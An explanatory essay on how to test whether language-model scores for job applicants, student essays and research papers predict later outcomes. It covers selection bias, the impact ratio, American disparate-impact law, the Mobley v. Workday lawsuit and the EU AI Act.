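A model can follow its rubric, treat men and women alike, and agree with experienced teachers or reviewers, yet still reward the wrong things, because the rubric and the reviewers may be wrong. Testers check for this by comparing scores with later outcomes. The degree to which scores predict those outcomes is called predictive validity. Employers usually look at job performance or retention, schools at later grades, and journals at citations or whether other researchers can replicate a result.

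### Comparing scores with outcomes

The cheapest test uses old applications, from before the employer used a model.

1. Choose the outcome in advance. For a freelancer like Marie, it could be whether the client accepted the work on time.
2. Have the model score the original documents, without anything that people added after the decision.
3. Hide the scores from whoever judges the outcome. A manager who knows that a new colleague scored 9 may rate her work more kindly.
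4. Compare the model's predictions with those of something simpler, such as a short skills test.
5. Run the regression described for essays, with the outcomes in place of the human scores, and compare the two sets of weights.

The fifth step shows which weights are wrong. In the Malt experiment, Gemini deducted about three times as much for missing experience as for a distant skill. If developers with one year's experience turned out to do nearly as well as those with five, while those with a distant skill often failed, the larger deduction should be for the distant skill.

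The weight given to experience is a good one to check first. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) found an average correlation of only 0.06 between earlier work experience and performance in a new job. That average covers many occupations and people whom employers had already screened, so five years of web development may still matter a lot to Malt's clients, but a penalty of 2.25 points needs evidence.

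### Outcomes are missing for the people who were rejected

An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. In an invented example, a model scores 200 applicants and the employer hires all 50 high scorers. A manager also hires ten low scorers who impressed her in a trial task.

| Model's score | Applicants | Would do well if hired | Hired | Hired and did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
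| High | 50 | 35 (70%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Low | 150 | 60 (40%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The model's scores are useful, since 70% of high scorers would do well and only 40% of low scorers would. In the employer's records, though, the low scorers did better (90% against 70%), because the manager picked the best of them. Without her ten hires, the employer would know only that 70% of its staff did well, and couldn't tell whether the model had helped.

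Even when some low scorers are hired, the scores of those hired usually vary less than the scores of all applicants, which weakens the correlation with performance. Psychologists correct for this with

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation among people hired and u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. If r is 0.20 and u is 2, then R is about 0.38. The formula assumes that the employer selected on the score alone and that the relationship is a straight line. The manager's ten hires break the first assumption, and no formula can recover what she saw in the trial task.

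A better solution is to hire, or at least give a paid trial to, a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. This is expensive, and an employer may refuse to do it for jobs where mistakes are dangerous. Scoring old applications is cheaper and still provides some of the same evidence, because the earlier process will have hired some people whom the model would reject.

Schools have less of a problem, since pupils with low marks stay in school and receive later grades. But a low mark can change those grades if it leads to extra help, which can make the model look wrong, or to a place in a lower set, which can make it look right. Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so testers can count their citations too, although the journal affects how many people read them.

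### Outcomes have their own biases

At the firms Lauren Rivera studied, managers who hired people who shared their hobbies might also have given them better performance ratings. A model that favored lacrosse players would then predict those ratings well, even if they did no better work than other employees. Retention has a similar weakness as a measure of good work, because people also leave jobs where colleagues treat them badly. A model trained to predict who stays could therefore screen out the groups that a firm treats worst.

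Citations partly reflect fame. If researchers cite papers from Harvard more than equally good papers from elsewhere, a model that adds points for Harvard will look like a better judge. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing papers from the same institution, or by using replication instead of citations. But replication is slow and expensive, and it tests whether a finding is reliable rather than whether it matters. Similarly, a student's later grades are a poor check on a model's preference for polished language if next year's teacher shares it.

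Testing a model on old papers is also difficult because its training data may include hundreds of later articles that praise a paper, in which case the model's high score partly reflects that praise. A fair test needs papers published after the model's training data ends, and several years to see how they are received.

### Evidence from hiring

The largest experiment connecting language models to outcomes after hiring, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between them. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made all the decisions. Among applicants assigned to the AI, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%.

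The last figure is calculated over everyone who applied. Starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, so the share of new employees who stayed barely changed (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99). The AI interviews therefore led recruiters to hire more people without noticeably worse early retention. People judged the answers, so this result is not evidence of the model's own standard of merit.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a model's judgment in *Better Together*. They randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer's job to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with a structured video interview by an AI. Final-stage interviewers, who didn't know which route a candidate had taken, passed 53% of those from the AI route and 29% of those from the ordinary one. The AI interview also provided more information about each applicant, so the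 gain may come from having an interview at all. To find out whether the model judged applicants well, people would have to score the same recorded interviews. The main outcome was also a human judgment rather than performance on the job.

Neither experiment tracked the job performance of people hired on the basis of a language model's résumé score. Most studies of résumé scores have tested them against something other than later job performance. According to Castleman and colleagues, earlier work measured accuracy by comparing models with human ratings or with an employer's past hires. They instead use pairs of candidates in which one has an extra qualification. This method avoids relying on anyone's taste, but it assumes that the qualifications in the job description are the ones that matter.

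*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests six small open models against two simple word-matching formulas. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B clearly beat both formulas on validity. A model with better validity did not necessarily make the same decision when only the presentation of a résumé changed, so an employer has to test validity and consistency separately.

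### Evidence for essays and papers

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca and colleagues (2026) compare the evidence needed to support different kinds of essay scoring. They argue that generative models require more evidence than programs like e-rater, which score measured features, because they are less transparent and may be less consistent. They show how to collect this evidence using argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Agreement with human raters is one part of the case for using a score. A school would also want to know whether the model gives the same essay the same score each time, whether it treats groups of pupils alike, and how its scores relate to other measures of writing.

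Later grades could be one of those measures. A tester would compare how well the model's marks and a teacher's marks for the same essays predict the next year's grades. Wolfram (2025) shows in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* that essays contain information that helps predict later education. He used a language model to turn short essays by British 11-year-olds into numbers, then trained a statistical model on them to predict how far the children would go in education. This differs from marking because the prediction could draw on signs of family background, which no teacher should reward.

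Human reviewers predict a paper's influence poorly, so a language model could match them without predicting it well. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. The organisers concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation among them.

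In *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had language models compare papers in pairs and combined the results into a ranking. This identified highly cited papers significantly better than having models rate each paper alone, but the selected papers were less novel in topic and came less evenly from different institutions. Well-known institutions attract citations, so part of the improvement could come from the models favoring those institutions. The study was a simulation and did not affect decisions on real papers. AAAI-26 let a model advise reviewers on real submissions, but those papers are too recent for citation counts to be very informative.

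### The impact ratio

American regulators have traditionally started with selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, as National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and a tool selects 240 women (24%) and 300 men (30%). The impact ratio is

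24 / 30 = 0.80,

which just passes. With 239 women selected, it would fail.

Suppose instead that the tool selected everyone whose profile summary had more than 80 words. Length has no bearing on whether someone can write code, but the ratio would be the same. A lottery would do even better, with a ratio close to 1. But a good coding test would fail, with a ratio of 0.67, if 20% of women and 30% of men passed it, perhaps because the women had had less access to training. The ratio compares the share of each group that the tool selected and doesn't show why those shares differ.

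The ratio is also imprecise in small samples. The 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.69 to 0.93 with 1,000 applicants in each group, and from 0.51 to 1.27 with 100 in each. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions in the study of Texas teaching applications, and the researchers relied on changed names instead. Because the ratio is only a rule of thumb, the federal guidelines also allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. The six-point gap between 1,000 women and 1,000 men is statistically significant, so the tool that counts words could still face a challenge.

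A ratio also depends on how lenient the tool is. In the fourteen-model audit, the ratio was still about 0.98 for Black names under the lenient GPT-3.5-turbo, but about 0.79 for men under the much stricter Claude 3 Haiku.

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish such ratios. Since July 2023, an automated tool that replaces or substantially assists a hiring or promotion decision must have had an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses it. If the tool gives scores rather than decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median and compares those shares. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the scores predict job performance.

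### Job-relatedness in American law

Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that, under civil rights law, any screening device must be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The principle comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs, and these requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones. Employees without diplomas who had joined before the requirement were doing those jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it hadn't shown that its requirements were related to the work.

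Congress later wrote this into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Applicants must first show that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group, even if no one intended it. The employer must then show that the procedure is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If it succeeds, applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact.

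An employer therefore has to defend a criterion only after someone has shown a disparity. If long summaries were equally common in every group the law protects, an applicant rejected for a short one would have no claim of this kind, even if the criterion were pointless.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe how employers can prove that a test is job-related. They can show that scores correlate with performance (predictive validity), that the test samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. The Trump administration is dismantling this guidance. In April 2025, the president ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's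 Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department argues that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

The opinion would also change the burden of proof. It treats common selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, as presumptively job-related, and National Law Review (2026) reports that plaintiffs would have to show that a practice is unreasonable. The opinion states the executive branch's position but doesn't bind courts as a statute or ruling would.

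On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines to the White House for review. Its agenda projected that the rule would be published in November and take effect in January 2027. The existing guidelines remain in place until such a rule takes effect. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the withdrawal would remove employers' safe harbour for validated tests but not their liability under Title VII. Applicants can still sue, and fourteen state attorneys general have said they will continue to enforce disparate impact law. Illinois already prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

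A separate EEOC proposal could matter more to testers because it would end the duty to keep validation records and data on applicants' race, sex and ethnicity. Without the demographic data, nobody could calculate an impact ratio for real applicants.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software, sued Workday in 2023. He and three other named plaintiffs allege that its AI tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age and disability. The tools compare an applicant's skills with a job's requirements, grade how well an application fits, and search past applicants for people to suggest. The case concerns AI screening in general rather than language models in particular. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications.

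In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim. In March 2026 she held that applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to HR Dive. In June she let most of the claims under California law go forward, and Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she then refused an early appeal on the age claims. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

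In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class that could include millions of applicants. They argue that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), the company argues that each customer configures the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. The judge plans to hold a hearing on the class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate or whether their criteria are job-related.

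An experiment could resolve much of the dispute over the class. Language models can weigh qualifications differently depending on the prompt and the employer's details, and Workday's software may also behave differently for each customer. An expert could run the same applications through several customers' settings and compare the scores. If the disparities were similar, one trial could reasonably cover everyone, but if they varied widely, Workday's objection would be much stronger.

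### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems before anyone proves a disparity. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to filter applications or evaluate candidates, and when schools use it to decide admissions or evaluate learning. It doesn't list peer review as a high-risk use. The employment category includes access to self-employment, so it can cover freelancers like Marie.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers and schools that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work and tell candidates or pupils about their use. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A ban on systems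 that infer emotions in workplaces and schools has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

The Act's requirements come closer than an impact ratio to testing whether a score is valid. Developers must state what their data are supposed to measure, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare how they measured that accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify whether accuracy means agreement with recruiters, with a rubric or with later performance. A developer could therefore report close agreement with past hiring decisions, even if those decisions had favoured applicants who rowed.

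People will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. An employer that just passed on the model's written justification could mislead them, since it may leave out what changed the score.
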